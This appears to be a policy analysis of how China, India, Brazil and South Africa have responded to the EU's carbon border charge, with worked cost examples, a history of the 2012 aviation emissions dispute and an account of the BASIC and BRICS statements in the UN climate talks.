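# How China, India, Brazil and South Africa have responded to the EU's carbon border charge

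## How the EU carbon charge works and why it rewards a carbon price at home

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a European Union charge on the greenhouse gases emitted in making certain goods imported into the bloc. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have been liable for the charge since 1 January 2026. If the producer has paid a carbon price in its own country, the importer may subtract that payment from the charge.

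Brazil, South Africa, India and China have all objected to the charge, both separately and in joint statements. All four have carbon prices or are setting them up. A condition on entry to a large market may therefore have united the countries it affected, pushed them towards similar rules, or both. Governments that want to require proof of safety before letting AI systems into their markets would face a similar problem.

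### Carbon leakage, coverage and timetable

Since 2005 the EU has run a carbon market, the Emissions Trading System (ETS), in which power plants and heavy industry must hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A steelmaker that buys allowances competes with steelmakers abroad that have no such cost. This difference can cause carbon leakage, in which production moves to places with looser climate rules, so the EU loses the plant and global emissions do not fall.

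The EU's older remedy was free allocation, which gave exposed industries most of their allowances without payment. Under Article 1 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), CBAM is to replace that remedy, so the border charge grows as free allocation shrinks. From the start, the article has also included the aim of creating "incentives for the reduction of emissions by operators in third countries".

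A country is exempt from the charge only if it takes part in the EU's carbon market or fully links its own market to it, and if its producers get no rebates beyond those the EU allows. None of the four countries is close to meeting these conditions. The EU may also sign agreements with other countries on how to take their carbon prices into account, but the charge would still apply.

From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They owe the charge on goods that have entered the EU since 1 January 2026, and will pay it by buying certificates. Under the Commission timetable set out in *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026), certificate sales open in February 2027, and importers must file their first annual declarations and hand over the matching certificates by 30 September 2027. Everything governments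 and exporters did in response up to the end of 2026 therefore came before anyone had paid the charge.

### Who pays

The EU importer is legally responsible for paying the charge, and a foreign producer, such as a steelworks in Gujarat, owes the EU nothing. Only an authorised CBAM declarant, normally the importer or its customs agent, may bring in the goods. The declarant files the declaration and surrenders the certificates.

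Exporters and their EU buyers bargain over who bears the cost of the charge. A buyer who can find cleaner steel elsewhere will make the exporter cut its price. If most suppliers face a similar charge, the EU price of steel rises and European customers bear more of the cost. ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026) cites a think-tank estimate that Indian steel and aluminium exporters will have to lower prices by 15 to 22% to stay competitive, which seems to assume that the exporter absorbs most of the charge. There is little evidence yet on how exporters and buyers actually split the cost.

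Paperwork is also a burden. A director of Chandan Steel, a Gujarat producer, told Das that some European customers who used to buy one or two containers, typically 20 to 25 tonnes, had stopped buying, and that such buyers were switching to finished steel goods. This is one firm's account, and the firm thought it too early to quantify the effect. It is also slightly puzzling, because the EU exempts importers of small yearly quantities. Either those buyers import more in total than they bought from Chandan, or the exemption has not reassured them.

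### From tonnes of carbon to euros

The charge starts from embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making a good, counted per tonne of product. For steel only the direct emissions of production count, and the emissions from generating purchased electricity stay out. The importer then subtracts an adjustment for the free allowances that EU producers still receive. Without it, imports would pay for emissions that EU competitors cover for free. The adjustment is a benchmark, a fixed emissions figure for an efficient plant, multiplied by the share of free allocation still in place:

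*Chargeable emissions = embedded emissions − (benchmark × remaining share of free allocation)*

*Bill = (chargeable emissions × certificate price) − deduction for a carbon price paid abroad*

A CBAM certificate covers one tonne of emissions, and its price follows the average auction price of EU allowances. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* lists official prices of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 for the second and €82.32 for the third. From 2027 the Commission will publish a price every week.

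One tonne of blast-furnace steel with embedded emissions of 2.2 tonnes would incur a charge of €64.82 in 2026 at a certificate price of €75. EU law withdraws free allocation slowly at first, and 97.5% remains in 2026. The deduction is therefore 97.5% of the EU steel benchmark of 1.37 tonnes, or 1.336 tonnes, which leaves 0.864 tonnes subject to the charge. ETV Bharat reports this benchmark, along with average emissions per tonne of steel of roughly 2.3 to 2.5 tonnes in India and 1.92 tonnes worldwide.

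In 2034, when free allocation is due to end, the adjustment is zero, so the importer pays €165 for all 2.2 tonnes.

The charge is low in the early years, especially for efficient plants, because at first nearly all of it falls on emissions above the benchmark. If a steelworks emitted exactly the benchmark of 1.37 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, its customer would pay a charge of less than €3 per tonne of steel in 2026.

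The full border charge, due in 2034 under the law as it stood at the end of 2026, may be delayed. On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed to keep free allowances for sectors including steel and cement until 2038, which would also delay the full charge until then, as Reuters reported in *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). Governments and the European Parliament still have to negotiate the proposal.

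### Default values and verification

An importer can establish embedded emissions with actual data from the plant, which an accredited verifier must check, or with a default value that the EU supplies for producers without verified data. The Commission calculates these values from country and sector data, then adds a mark-up. In a notice quoted by The Indian Express (2026), the US Trade Representative called the mark-up "punitive" and said it was meant to encourage the use of company-level data.

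In the example, a 10% mark-up would add 0.22 tonnes to a default value of 2.2, which at €75 a tonne would add €16.50 to the charge on each tonne of steel. A plant cleaner than its national average would lose more, because the default value also doesn't reflect its lower emissions.

Importers can use a foreign producer's emissions data only if the producer calculated them by the EU's method. Otherwise, they must use default values (CMS, *CBAM implementation package published and proposals for future expansion*). In December 2025 the Commission adopted eight implementing acts and one delegated act (National Law Review, *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, 2026), one of which sets out this method. Verifiers could not apply to join the EU's registry until 1 September 2026, eight months after liability began.

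### The deduction for a carbon price paid abroad

The European Commission counted about 80 carbon pricing instruments in 2025, covering about 28% of global emissions. Few charge a price close to the EU's, and many give out most of their allowances for free. The EU therefore had to decide what counts as having paid a carbon price.

Under Article 9 of the regulation, an importer may claim a reduction only for a carbon price "effectively paid", after subtracting any rebate or other compensation. The Commission put out draft detailed rules for a four-week consultation on 13 May 2026, as Bledsoe, Brisson and colleagues (2026) describe in *European Commission Publishes Draft Implementing Rules on CBAM Carbon Price Deductions*. It signed the final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2498, on 5 November and issued it on 16 November, and the regulation applies retroactively from 1 January. The dates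 for the final version come from a notice by Vietnam's trade office in Brussels, which Báo Mới carried as *EU ban hành quy định về khấu trừ giá carbon đã trả*.

To be deducted from the EU charge, a foreign carbon price must come from a compulsory tax, levy or emissions trading system. It must apply to goods sold at home as well as to exports. Free allowances, exemptions, reduced rates and refunds all reduce the amount that can be deducted. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists these conditions and names China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom among the places whose schemes the EU recognises.

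EU recognition of a country's carbon scheme does not by itself reduce the charge. In China, only allowances that firms have bought can count towards a deduction, as the business outlet Caixin reported in *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). India's scheme is on the list of recognised schemes, although its steelworks had no emission targets for the 2025–26 financial year, as Dinakar (2026) documents in *The hazy road to Antalya*.

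An importer that uses actual emissions data can claim either the carbon price the plant paid, if an independent body certifies it, or a default carbon price, which the Commission may publish for each country from 2027. An importer that uses default emissions values can claim only the default carbon price. The importer then converts the amount claimed into certificates at the year's average certificate price.

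### Which treasury collects the money

If the steelworks' own government charges €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with no free allowances or refunds, the plant pays €22 on its 2.2 tonnes. The importer then deducts that €22 from the EU bill.

| One tonne of steel, 2.2 tonnes of emissions, certificates at €75 | 2026 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| EU bill with no carbon price at home | €64.82 | €165.00 |
| Payment to the home treasury at €10 per tonne | €22.00 | €22.00 |
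| EU bill after the deduction | €42.82 | €143.00 |
| Total carbon cost of the tonne of steel | €64.82 | €165.00 |

The top and bottom rows are equal, so a home carbon price adds nothing to the total cost of steel sold to the EU. It moves €22 from European treasuries to the exporting country's own. If a finance ministry doesn't charge its exporters for carbon, the EU collects that money instead. This revenue argument is the main reason to expect CBAM to spread carbon pricing. Before the final text came out, the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments with carbon markets, wrote that the deduction rules were expected to promote wider uptake of carbon pricing.

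The steelworks pays the carbon price at home, but the importer gets the deduction. The steelworks therefore recovers its €22 only if it can charge its customer more.

The Commission has proposed a Temporary Decarbonisation Fund for energy-intensive industries in the EU, which member states would finance with 25% of their revenue from CBAM certificates, according to EY (2025). The Indian or South African government can fairly say that money from its exporters' trade would help their European competitors to modernise. It can use that as a reason to oppose the charge or to collect the money first through a carbon price at home.

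### Why the incentive is weaker than it looks

A home carbon price normally falls on everything a plant makes. The saving applies only to what the plant sells to the EU.

If the same steelworks makes 100 tonnes of steel and sends 5 of them to the EU, it pays its own government €2,200 at a carbon price of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The EU bill falls by €22 for each exported tonne, a total of €110. Even if the exporter captures the whole saving, the carbon price leaves the plant and its other customers €2,090 worse off. Of every euro the government collects, five cents would otherwise have gone to the EU, and the other 95 come from domestic industry and its customers.

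The ratio is the share of output that goes to the EU, in 2034 as in 2026, so it does not improve as CBAM tightens. But the tightening does raise the home price at which the deduction runs out. In the example, a home price of about €29 would eliminate the EU bill in 2026, and anything above that would earn no further saving. By 2034 the limit is the full €75.

Under the November 2026 rules, a home carbon price can be deducted from the EU charge only if it applies to all of an installation's goods, whatever their destination. A government that collected the €110 only on exports to the EU would therefore not earn its exporters a deduction. Refunding the money to the steelworks would not work either, because a refund reduces the deduction.

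A government can still make the scheme cheap for industry by giving away most allowances. If 95% are free, the plant in the example pays €1.10 per tonne of steel instead of €22, and the deduction from the EU charge also falls to €1.10. The country then has a carbon market but collects very little revenue from it.

Firms also have a cheaper way to lower their EU bill than lobbying for a carbon tax at home. A company with one clean steel plant and one dirty one can send the clean plant's steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. This practice, known in the trade as resource shuffling, does not change total emissions.

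The revenue argument still holds for the exporting country as a whole, which gains the €110 and keeps the other €2,090 at home for the government to spend. But the steel industry loses money, and so do the builders and carmakers who buy its steel. Where the EU buys 5% of a country's steel output, the deduction can help a finance ministry that already wants a carbon price, but it seems unlikely to persuade one that doesn't.

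### Changes to the charge since 2023

The EU has amended CBAM once and has agreed in outline to do so again. The October 2025 amendment mostly eased the rules for importers. It exempted those that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, though the exemption excludes hydrogen and electricity. The Commission must keep the threshold under review so that no more than 1% of embedded emissions escape the charge. The amendment also moved the annual declaration to 30 September and let importers use default carbon prices. Importers must now hold certificates each quarter for 50% of their emissions, down from 80%, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM*.

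The United States had asked for such relief. In an August 2025 joint statement on trade, the EU noted American concerns about small businesses and promised to work on "additional flexibilities" beyond the new exemption.

The next change, by contrast, would strengthen the mechanism. The member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on it on 1 December 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). From 1 January 2028 the charge would also cover 417 downstream products, which contain a lot of steel or aluminium and have undergone only minor processing. Importers can avoid CBAM today by buying such goods instead of raw steel, as Chandan Steel's former customers seem to have done. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* puts the rise in the yearly value of covered imports at €111 billion to €265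 billion. The deal also gives the Commission stronger powers against resource shuffling and creates a procedure for temporary exemptions when the EU market suffers serious harm. The Council and the Parliament still have to adopt it formally.

The extension applies the charge to a larger share of an exporting country's output, which increases the benefit of a carbon price at home but also gives more industries a reason to complain.

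### BASIC, BRICS and what would count as a response

Brazil, South Africa, India and China negotiate together in the UN climate talks as the BASIC group. Their shared objection to CBAM rests on a principle of the 1992 UN climate convention, common but differentiated responsibilities, under which a country's duties depend on its past emissions and its means. CBAM charges the same price for a tonne of carbon dioxide from a poor country as from a rich one. In the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), Alfonso Medinilla of the European Centre for Development Policy Management traces much of the criticism to the EU's decision to impose its internal carbon price on foreign goods unilaterally. The EU argues that its own producers face the same price. Whether that satisfies trade law is now before the World Trade Organization.

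A counter-coalition is a group of states that make sacrifices together to defeat or replace the EU's condition. A joint objection falls short because it demands very little of the governments that sign it, even if all four do. Coordinated tariffs on EU goods would qualify, as would a common refusal to supply emissions data despite lost sales, or a rival scheme whose members accepted its obligations. A jointly funded and argued legal complaint would be a weaker example. Retaliation by one country alone would show resolve, but it would not amount to a coalition.

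Convergence with the EU is formal when a country adopts the same kind of rule, here a binding carbon price on the industries that CBAM covers or a border charge of its own. It is effective when the rule is strict enough to change what firms do. This can be judged by the price firms face, the share of emissions they pay for, and any resulting change in fuels, investment or output.

The EU's deduction depends only on what firms have paid for carbon, so it is an incomplete measure of how well a scheme works. A steelworks that gets all its allowances free still earns money from every tonne it avoids emitting if it can sell the allowances it does not need. Such a scheme could change firms' behaviour without qualifying for any deduction. Free allocation is a warning sign that a scheme may be weak, but judging its effectiveness also requires checking whether allowances are scarce and how much a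 firm gains by cutting one more tonne.

A country can pass either convergence test for reasons unrelated to the EU. South Africa's carbon tax dates from 2019, four years before the EU adopted CBAM. A carbon price introduced after the EU charge is evidence of the charge's influence only if domestic plans do not already explain it.

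## The earlier dispute over airline emissions

The EU had tried to charge foreign companies for carbon once before CBAM. From 1 January 2012, it required every airline using its airports to take part in its carbon market. China and India told their airlines not to comply, and China held up orders for European aircraft. Brazil and South Africa also joined the protest. In November 2012, the EU suspended the requirement for flights to and from the rest of the world. The suspension is the clearest case so far of opponents making the EU retreat from a carbon charge.

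### A charge on the whole flight

Under a 2008 directive, airlines had to surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted on any flight that took off or landed in the EU. The requirement covered the whole route, so an airline flying from Beijing to Paris needed allowances for its emissions over China as well as Europe.

The cost was small. The EU would at first give airlines 85% of their allowances free, and they did not have to surrender any until April 2013. A commentary in Project Syndicate estimated that a one-way trip from Beijing to Paris would cost between €1.50 and €7.52 more.

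Foreign governments mostly contested the EU's right to charge at all. They argued that the EU was pricing emissions in other countries' airspace, over which those countries have sovereignty under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. In an internal briefing note, the Council of the European Union's *ICAO* (2011), EU officials countered that the obligation arose from taking off or landing in the EU and that the EU did not regulate what aircraft did elsewhere.

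Developing countries also complained that the charge treated them the same as rich countries, according to *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*, an analysis by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA). EU officials had expected this argument too. They believed the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities applied to the measures states take in their own markets and did not exempt companies active in a particular market.

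The directive had a provision roughly similar to CBAM's deduction. If another country took its own steps to reduce the climate impact of flights to the EU, the Commission could exempt those flights. Airlines would still have had to pay for flights from the EU to that country.

### From declarations to boycotts

In June 2011 South Africa asked the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation body, to discuss the scheme. India then invited the Council's non-EU members and several other states to Delhi, where 21 governments adopted a *Joint Declaration* on 30 September. The signatories, who included the BASIC four, the United States, Japan and Russia, called the EU's plan inconsistent with international law and said they would keep working together to oppose it. The ICAO Council adopted the declaration on 2 November, after 26 of its 36 members had backed a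 paper making the same demand as the declaration. EU officials had expected to lose, and thought the decision would carry political weight but no legal force.

US airlines had meanwhile gone to court. On 21 December 2011, eleven days before the scheme began, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, upheld the directive. It found no breach of customary international law or of the EU–US "open skies" agreement (*La directive intégrant des activités aériennes dans le système communautaire*, 2011).

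On 6 February 2012, China's aviation regulator, acting for the cabinet, forbade the country's airlines to pay the charge, or to raise fares because of it, without government permission, as reported in China Daily's *China bans airlines into EU carbon scheme* (2012). The government could still let them comply later, and the Commission pointed out that Chinese airlines had already registered for their free allowances.

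Two weeks later the opponents met in Moscow. The text in Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on Climate Change (Feb12/05)* (2012) lists 23 governments, again including the BASIC four and the United States, although The Hindu reported that 29 of the 33 countries attending signed. An annex listed possible countermeasures, including barring airlines from taking part in the scheme, imposing levies on European carriers, suspending talks on new routes for them, and filing a formal complaint under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention.

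The Moscow declaration was a joint objection that listed possible reprisals, but the governments promised only to consider them, so none was committed to bear a cost. According to Reuters' report of the meeting, which Third World Network reprinted, the final text dropped a clause on reopening trade agreements in other sectors. Russia's deputy transport minister said each state would choose its own response.

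India's aviation minister told parliament on 22 March that no Indian carrier would submit the emissions figures due at the end of that month, according to TradeArabia's *India joins China in boycott of EU carbon scheme* (2012). India was negotiating a trade agreement with the EU at the time, and a former member of the European Parliament warned that the boycott could make the agreement almost impossible to ratify. By late May ten Chinese and Indian airlines had refused to provide data, at the risk of losing access to EU airports. The Indian minister threatened to retaliate in kind against any sanctions, according to TravelMole's *India warns EU over airline carbon tax* (2012).

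### The Airbus orders

On 8 March 2012 Airbus disclosed that the Chinese government was refusing to approve 35 orders for A330 long-haul jets, and that another ten orders, for A380s, were under threat. Eco-Business' *Airbus says China blocking orders over EU scheme* gives their combined list price as $12 billion. Other reports value the blocked orders at between $11 billion and $14 billion. World of Aviation's *China blocks Airbus orders over EU carbon price* (2012) quotes Louis Gallois, head of Airbus's parent company, calling the planemaker a "hostage" to the dispute.

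The delay hurt Airbus sooner than China. In a November 2012 letter, Airbus's chief executive, Fabrice Brégier, listed 45 blocked A330s for four Chinese airlines, with the first deliveries tentatively due in mid-2013. Aircraft makers order the parts with the longest lead times about a year ahead, according to Fox Business' *Airbus to China*, which carries a Reuters report on the letter. Airbus therefore had to decide on parts in mid-2012, a year before any Chinese airline would have missed an aircraft. Airbus said the blocked orders put 2,000 jobs at risk.

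### The law in Washington and the pause in Brussels

The US Senate voted in September 2012 to shield American airlines from the scheme. The House passed the bill on 13 November, and President Obama signed it on 27 November. Congress's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012) requires the transportation secretary to bar US airlines from taking part if a ban is in the public interest, and to hold a public hearing before imposing one.

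By then the EU had stepped back. On 9 November the ICAO Council agreed to set up a high-level group on a global scheme (IISD, 2012). Three days later Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, announced that the EU would "stop the clock". Airlines would not have to surrender allowances in April 2013 for their 2012 flights to and from the EU, though flights within it remained in the EU scheme. The Commission called this a gesture of good faith (EuropaWire, 2012). Hedegaard warned that the obligation would return automatically if the ICAO assembly of autumn 2013 produced nothing.

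A year earlier, EU officials had proposed telling other governments that even a very short suspension would need full legislation, which normally took two years or more. The Commission was now proposing such legislation, five months before the first allowances were due.

Several people claimed credit for the EU's delay. Volcovici reported in *Obama signs bill shielding U.S. airlines from EU carbon fees* that the American bill's sponsors said it had pushed the EU into it. Brégier wrote to China's aviation regulator that Airbus had been "very active" on China's side and asked it to approve all 45 aircraft. He had a strong reason to exaggerate, so his letter is good evidence that Airbus lobbied but weaker evidence that the lobbying decided the outcome.

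China approved 18 of the aircraft in April 2013 and kept the other 27 on hold while it waited for the outcome of the global talks. Those 27 aircraft went ahead in March 2014, during Xi Jinping's visit to Paris. AIN's *Airbus Inks China Deals as Governments Break Ice on ETS* (2014) described this as the end of the dispute.

### What replaced the charge

In 2016 ICAO's members approved the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Under CORSIA, airlines must offset emissions above a baseline, now 85% of the 2019 level, by buying and cancelling carbon credits that pay for emission cuts elsewhere. If airlines on the covered routes emitted 10% more than in 2019, they would together have to offset 25 tonnes out of every 110, or about 23%.

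The EU limits the number of allowances in its carbon market, whereas CORSIA sets no limit on aviation emissions as long as airlines keep buying credits. Participation in CORSIA is voluntary until the end of 2026. It becomes mandatory in 2027, with exemptions including flights to and from the least developed countries and small island states, according to Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms*.

CORSIA reaches routes that the original EU rule could never have charged, such as those between Asia and the Americas. But Euronews (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that it covers only about 60% of carbon dioxide from international aviation, below the 70% that the article gives as the EU's own threshold for sufficient coverage.

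### The 2026 proposal on departing flights

The long-haul exemption was still in place in 2026, more than thirteen years after the one-year pause began. EU law required the Commission to assess CORSIA by 1 July that year and, if the scheme was too weak, to propose charging flights that leave Europe. Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* explains that the Commission concluded ICAO had not "yet" strengthened the scheme enough.

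On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed to charge flights departing from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. The charge would run from 2029 to 2032. It would apply to flights to Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not to the United States, China, India, Brazil or Japan, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe*. South Africa is also far outside the 5,000-kilometre radius, so flights to all four BASIC countries would be exempt. Commercial flights arriving from outside the area, which the 2008 directive covered, would also remain exempt.

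Officials told the Financial Times that the Commission had first planned to cover all departing flights, according to Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026). Its transport, industry and trade departments resisted, partly because they feared trade retaliation. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculates in *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* that the narrower version leaves 47% of European aviation exempt from carbon pricing and forgoes about €4.2 billion in revenue.

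The EU also has a commercial reason for including the nearer countries. The climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, justified the extension partly by saying that quite a few countries subsidise their airlines in ways the EU does not, S&P Global reported. That explains why the extension covers the Gulf hubs, but not why it excludes New York and Beijing.

ICAO (2026) objected even to this version on the day it appeared, arguing that it would undermine the only global scheme. The Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal. According to GreenAir News, a further review of CORSIA in 2032 could either again limit the EU scheme to flights within Europe or extend it to all departures.

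### Retreat or bargaining tactic

Supporters of the EU scheme credited it with forcing ICAO to act. In the Environmental Defense Fund's *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution*, the group's lawyer Annie Petsonk called it "the one lever that actually moved ICAO" to serious discussions after 15 years of inaction. In their view, the EU threatened a charge to get a global agreement and suspended the charge once talks were under way.

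The EU's conduct before the pause fits this account fairly well. The directive provided for a review if governments reached a global agreement, and by October 2011 EU officials were already offering to adapt the scheme if that happened. They also planned to press ICAO to speed up its work on global measures.

The terms of the exchange are harder to explain if the EU was using the charge purely as leverage, because it would then have had reason to keep the charge in force until it had an agreement worth having. In November 2012 it accepted a working group, and CORSIA came four years later. The threat to bring the charge back automatically also lost credibility, since the Commission found CORSIA inadequate in 2026 and still proposed to exempt the countries best able to retaliate.

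Both accounts can be partly right. The EU charge probably explains why ICAO adopted a global scheme when it did, and the retaliation probably explains why the EU accepted such a weak one. The effect of the retaliation is encouraging for CBAM's opponents, but to repeat it they would need to recreate the conditions that gave them leverage in 2012.

### Why the pressure worked

American opposition mattered even though the US law came too late to cause the pause. Because the United States and China both objected, the EU could not treat the protest as a dispute with developing countries, or with China alone. US airlines had brought the court case, and the Senate's vote was unanimous. The EU also faced a real possibility that airlines from several of its largest aviation markets would refuse to comply at the same time.

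China could put pressure on a single, valuable European company, Airbus, which could count the orders it stood to lose and appeal directly to European leaders. Brégier wrote that he had made the dispute one of his top priorities since taking over in June 2012. Retaliation spread across thousands of exporters might have cost Europe as much in total without giving any one of them as strong a reason to lobby.

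Resistance was also easier because governments had only a handful of firms to instruct. The airlines themselves owed the allowances, so one regulator could produce open defiance by ordering them not to comply. The EU then had to punish the airlines or let them fly without paying while their competitors paid. It could not exempt all foreign carriers either, because its officials believed that charging only EU airlines would breach the Chicago Convention's rule against discrimination by nationality.

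CBAM is much harder to boycott in this way, because the importer owes the charge. If the Indian government barred a steelworks from sharing its emissions data, the customer would still have to pay a charge based on the EU's default value for emissions.

ICAO had a mandate to work on aviation emissions, an assembly due the following autumn and a Council on which the opponents held a large majority, so the EU could back down by presenting the pause as support for a global solution. No equivalent body exists for steel, cement and fertiliser. Opponents of CBAM have therefore had to take their case to the World Trade Organization and to the UN climate talks, which work by consensus and have no power over the EU's trade rules.

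## Joint statements by BASIC and BRICS and the dispute in the UN climate talks

BASIC ministers objected to a carbon charge at the EU's border before the EU had formally proposed one. The four governments have since repeated the objection as BASIC and within BRICS, a wider group that also includes Russia and several newer members. In 2024 they asked the UN climate talks to take up the matter. The talks have so far led to a series of discussions on trade measures, but no decision against CBAM.

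### The wording of the joint statements

In April 2021, three months before the European Commission published its proposal, ministers from the four countries met online with India in the chair. Only one sentence of their 21-paragraph joint statement, BASIC (2021), concerns the charge. They expressed "grave concern" about plans for trade barriers "such as unilateral carbon border adjustment", which they called discriminatory and contrary to the principles of equity and of common but differentiated responsibilities. They did not say what they would do if the EU went ahead.

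The BASIC ministers used stronger language in November 2022 at COP27, the UN climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh. In BASIC (2022), they wrote that unilateral measures such as carbon border taxes "must be avoided" because these could distort markets and deepen mistrust between governments. They also called for a "united solidarity response by developing countries" to any unfair shifting of responsibilities onto those countries.

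A counter-coalition would need a united response of this kind, but the ministers did not say what measures any government would take or what would trigger them. The governments that met in Moscow in 2012 over airline emissions had at least listed possible reprisals, though none promised to use them.

In both statements the ministers also described what each member was doing about its own emissions, counting South Africa's carbon tax among the achievements in 2021 and China's national carbon market in 2022. They objected to the EU imposing a carbon price on other countries' producers without agreement, but evidently not to carbon prices as such, so a government could sign the statements and introduce its own carbon price without contradicting itself.

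BRICS leaders met in New Delhi in September 2026, eight months after importers became liable for the charge. In their declaration, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Brics calls for just, equitable energy transition, slams EU carbon border tax*, they opposed "unilateral, punitive, discriminatory and protectionist measures that are not in line with international law" and gave carbon border adjustment mechanisms as the example. They were also concerned that such measures undermine developing countries' efforts to cope with the effects of climate change.

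Neither BASIC statement had claimed that the charge was illegal. The legal argument suits BRICS better than the fairness argument because the 1992 climate convention lists Russia with the industrialised countries, so Russia cannot easily invoke differentiated responsibilities. If CBAM breaks international law, it wrongs Russian exporters as much as Indian ones. A World Trade Organization panel is now considering whether it does.

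Li Shuo, who directs the China Climate Hub at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Hindustan Times that the leaders were signalling that they intended to define the terms of their own energy transition. He pointed to their rejection of carbon border taxes and their insistence on a continuing role for fossil fuels. But the sentence on CBAM does not commit governments to act, and they give up nothing by agreeing to it.

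### The BRICS carbon markets partnership

The leaders did take one practical step in New Delhi by welcoming the start of work under a memorandum of understanding on a BRICS Carbon Markets Partnership. Amrendra Pratap Singh, a public policy scholar, writes in a Hindustan Times opinion piece that members are to help one another build the skills to run carbon markets, exchange experience, and align those markets with their national climate strategies.

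Singh presents the partnership as part of an attempt to build alternatives to the EU's arrangements, but the purposes he lists are more modest. A rival standard would need at least a common method of counting emissions and a promise by members to accept one another's figures. To put pressure on the EU, members would also have to reward use of the standard, for example by giving steel certified under the BRICS method easier access to their own markets. Singh urges India to use BRICS cooperation to develop common approaches to tracking and certifying emissions, which suggests that members had not yet agreed on any.

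Even a common method would help exporters only if the importing country accepted it, and the EU accepts plant data only if they are calculated by its own method. Unless the BRICS countries adopted a method compatible with the EU's, a steelworks would have to do the calculation twice. The problem will grow in January 2027, when the United Kingdom plans to start its own border charge. Singh warns that smaller firms cannot afford repeated assessments under separate national regimes.

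Based on this description, the partnership is more likely to prepare its members for CBAM than to challenge it. Officials who learn to run a carbon market and check a factory's emissions gain the skills they need to get their exporters a deduction from the EU charge. The partnership could become more of a challenge to CBAM if members later agreed to trade with one another on terms the EU did not set.

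### Why BASIC wanted a place on the agenda

Around 200 governments meet each year at the conference of the parties, or COP, to the UN climate convention. They decide by consensus and must agree on the agenda before they can begin. A subject on the agenda gets negotiating time and a draft text. Under Rule 16 of the draft rules of procedure, an item that governments fail to finish automatically returns at the next session. Opponents of CBAM could therefore have used an agenda item to make the EU defend its charge every year.

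Governments can also use the agenda as leverage, since a dispute over it holds up the rest of the talks. At COP29 in Baku in 2024, BASIC's request for an agenda item on trade measures delayed the opening of the conference.

Developing countries made some progress in Baku through response measures, an existing strand of the talks that deals with the effects of climate policies on other economies. Countries agreed on a four-year work plan that included the "cross-border impacts" of measures to combat climate change. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) describes this as the first formal space in the climate talks for assessing trade-related climate measures.

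### What the opponents won and lost at COP30

A year later, at COP30 in the Brazilian city of Belém, Bolivia proposed an agenda item on "trade-restrictive unilateral measures" on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDCs), a negotiating group that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia. Governments also proposed items on climate finance, the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and data transparency. Brazil, which held the presidency, avoided another delay by promising to hold its own consultations on all four subjects.

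In these consultations, the LMDCs asked to make trade a recurring agenda item. The African Group wanted a system for countries to report their trade measures to the UN climate body, and Tuvalu supported a dialogue. Russia warned that "killing off" the subject again would poison other negotiations. The presidency listed five options on 16 November and cut them to four on 18 November.

In the end governments chose the dialogue, which does not require anyone to disclose or change a trade measure. It will be held at each mid-year session in Bonn from 2026 to 2028, with the World Trade Organization and two other international trade bodies taking part. After a high-level event in 2028, officials will write a report summarising the discussions at that event.

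The timetable also favours the EU. By the time of the high-level event, importers will have filed their first annual CBAM declarations, and the EU may have extended the charge to many more products.

The COP30 decision was nonetheless the first by any COP to mention unilateral trade measures. According to the consultancy Oxford Economics, countries reaffirmed that climate measures, "including unilateral ones, should not constitute" arbitrary or discriminatory restrictions on trade. The wording follows Article 3.5 of the 1992 convention, so governments had accepted this rule long before CBAM existed. The rule does not forbid countries from acting alone, and the EU can endorse it while denying that its charge is arbitrary or discriminatory.

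Opponents had tried to get more pointed language into other decisions. A draft decision on a programme to support workers and communities in the move away from fossil fuels noted "with concern" the potential impact of CBAM, but negotiators removed every reference to trade from the final version. They also deleted the phrase "trade barriers" from a decision on technology. They dropped a reference to unilateral trade measures from the decision on response measures, though that decision provides for a two-day global dialogue every year from 2026 to 2029.

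Avantika Goswami of the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, told Carbon Brief that the lack of a formal agenda item was "not ideal". But she welcomed the dialogues because they would raise the subject's profile and give countries a forum for their concerns. Her assessment seems fair, since the charge's opponents had made trade one of the most contentious issues of the conference, as the American think tank C2ES (2026) noted, but secured only talks on the subject.

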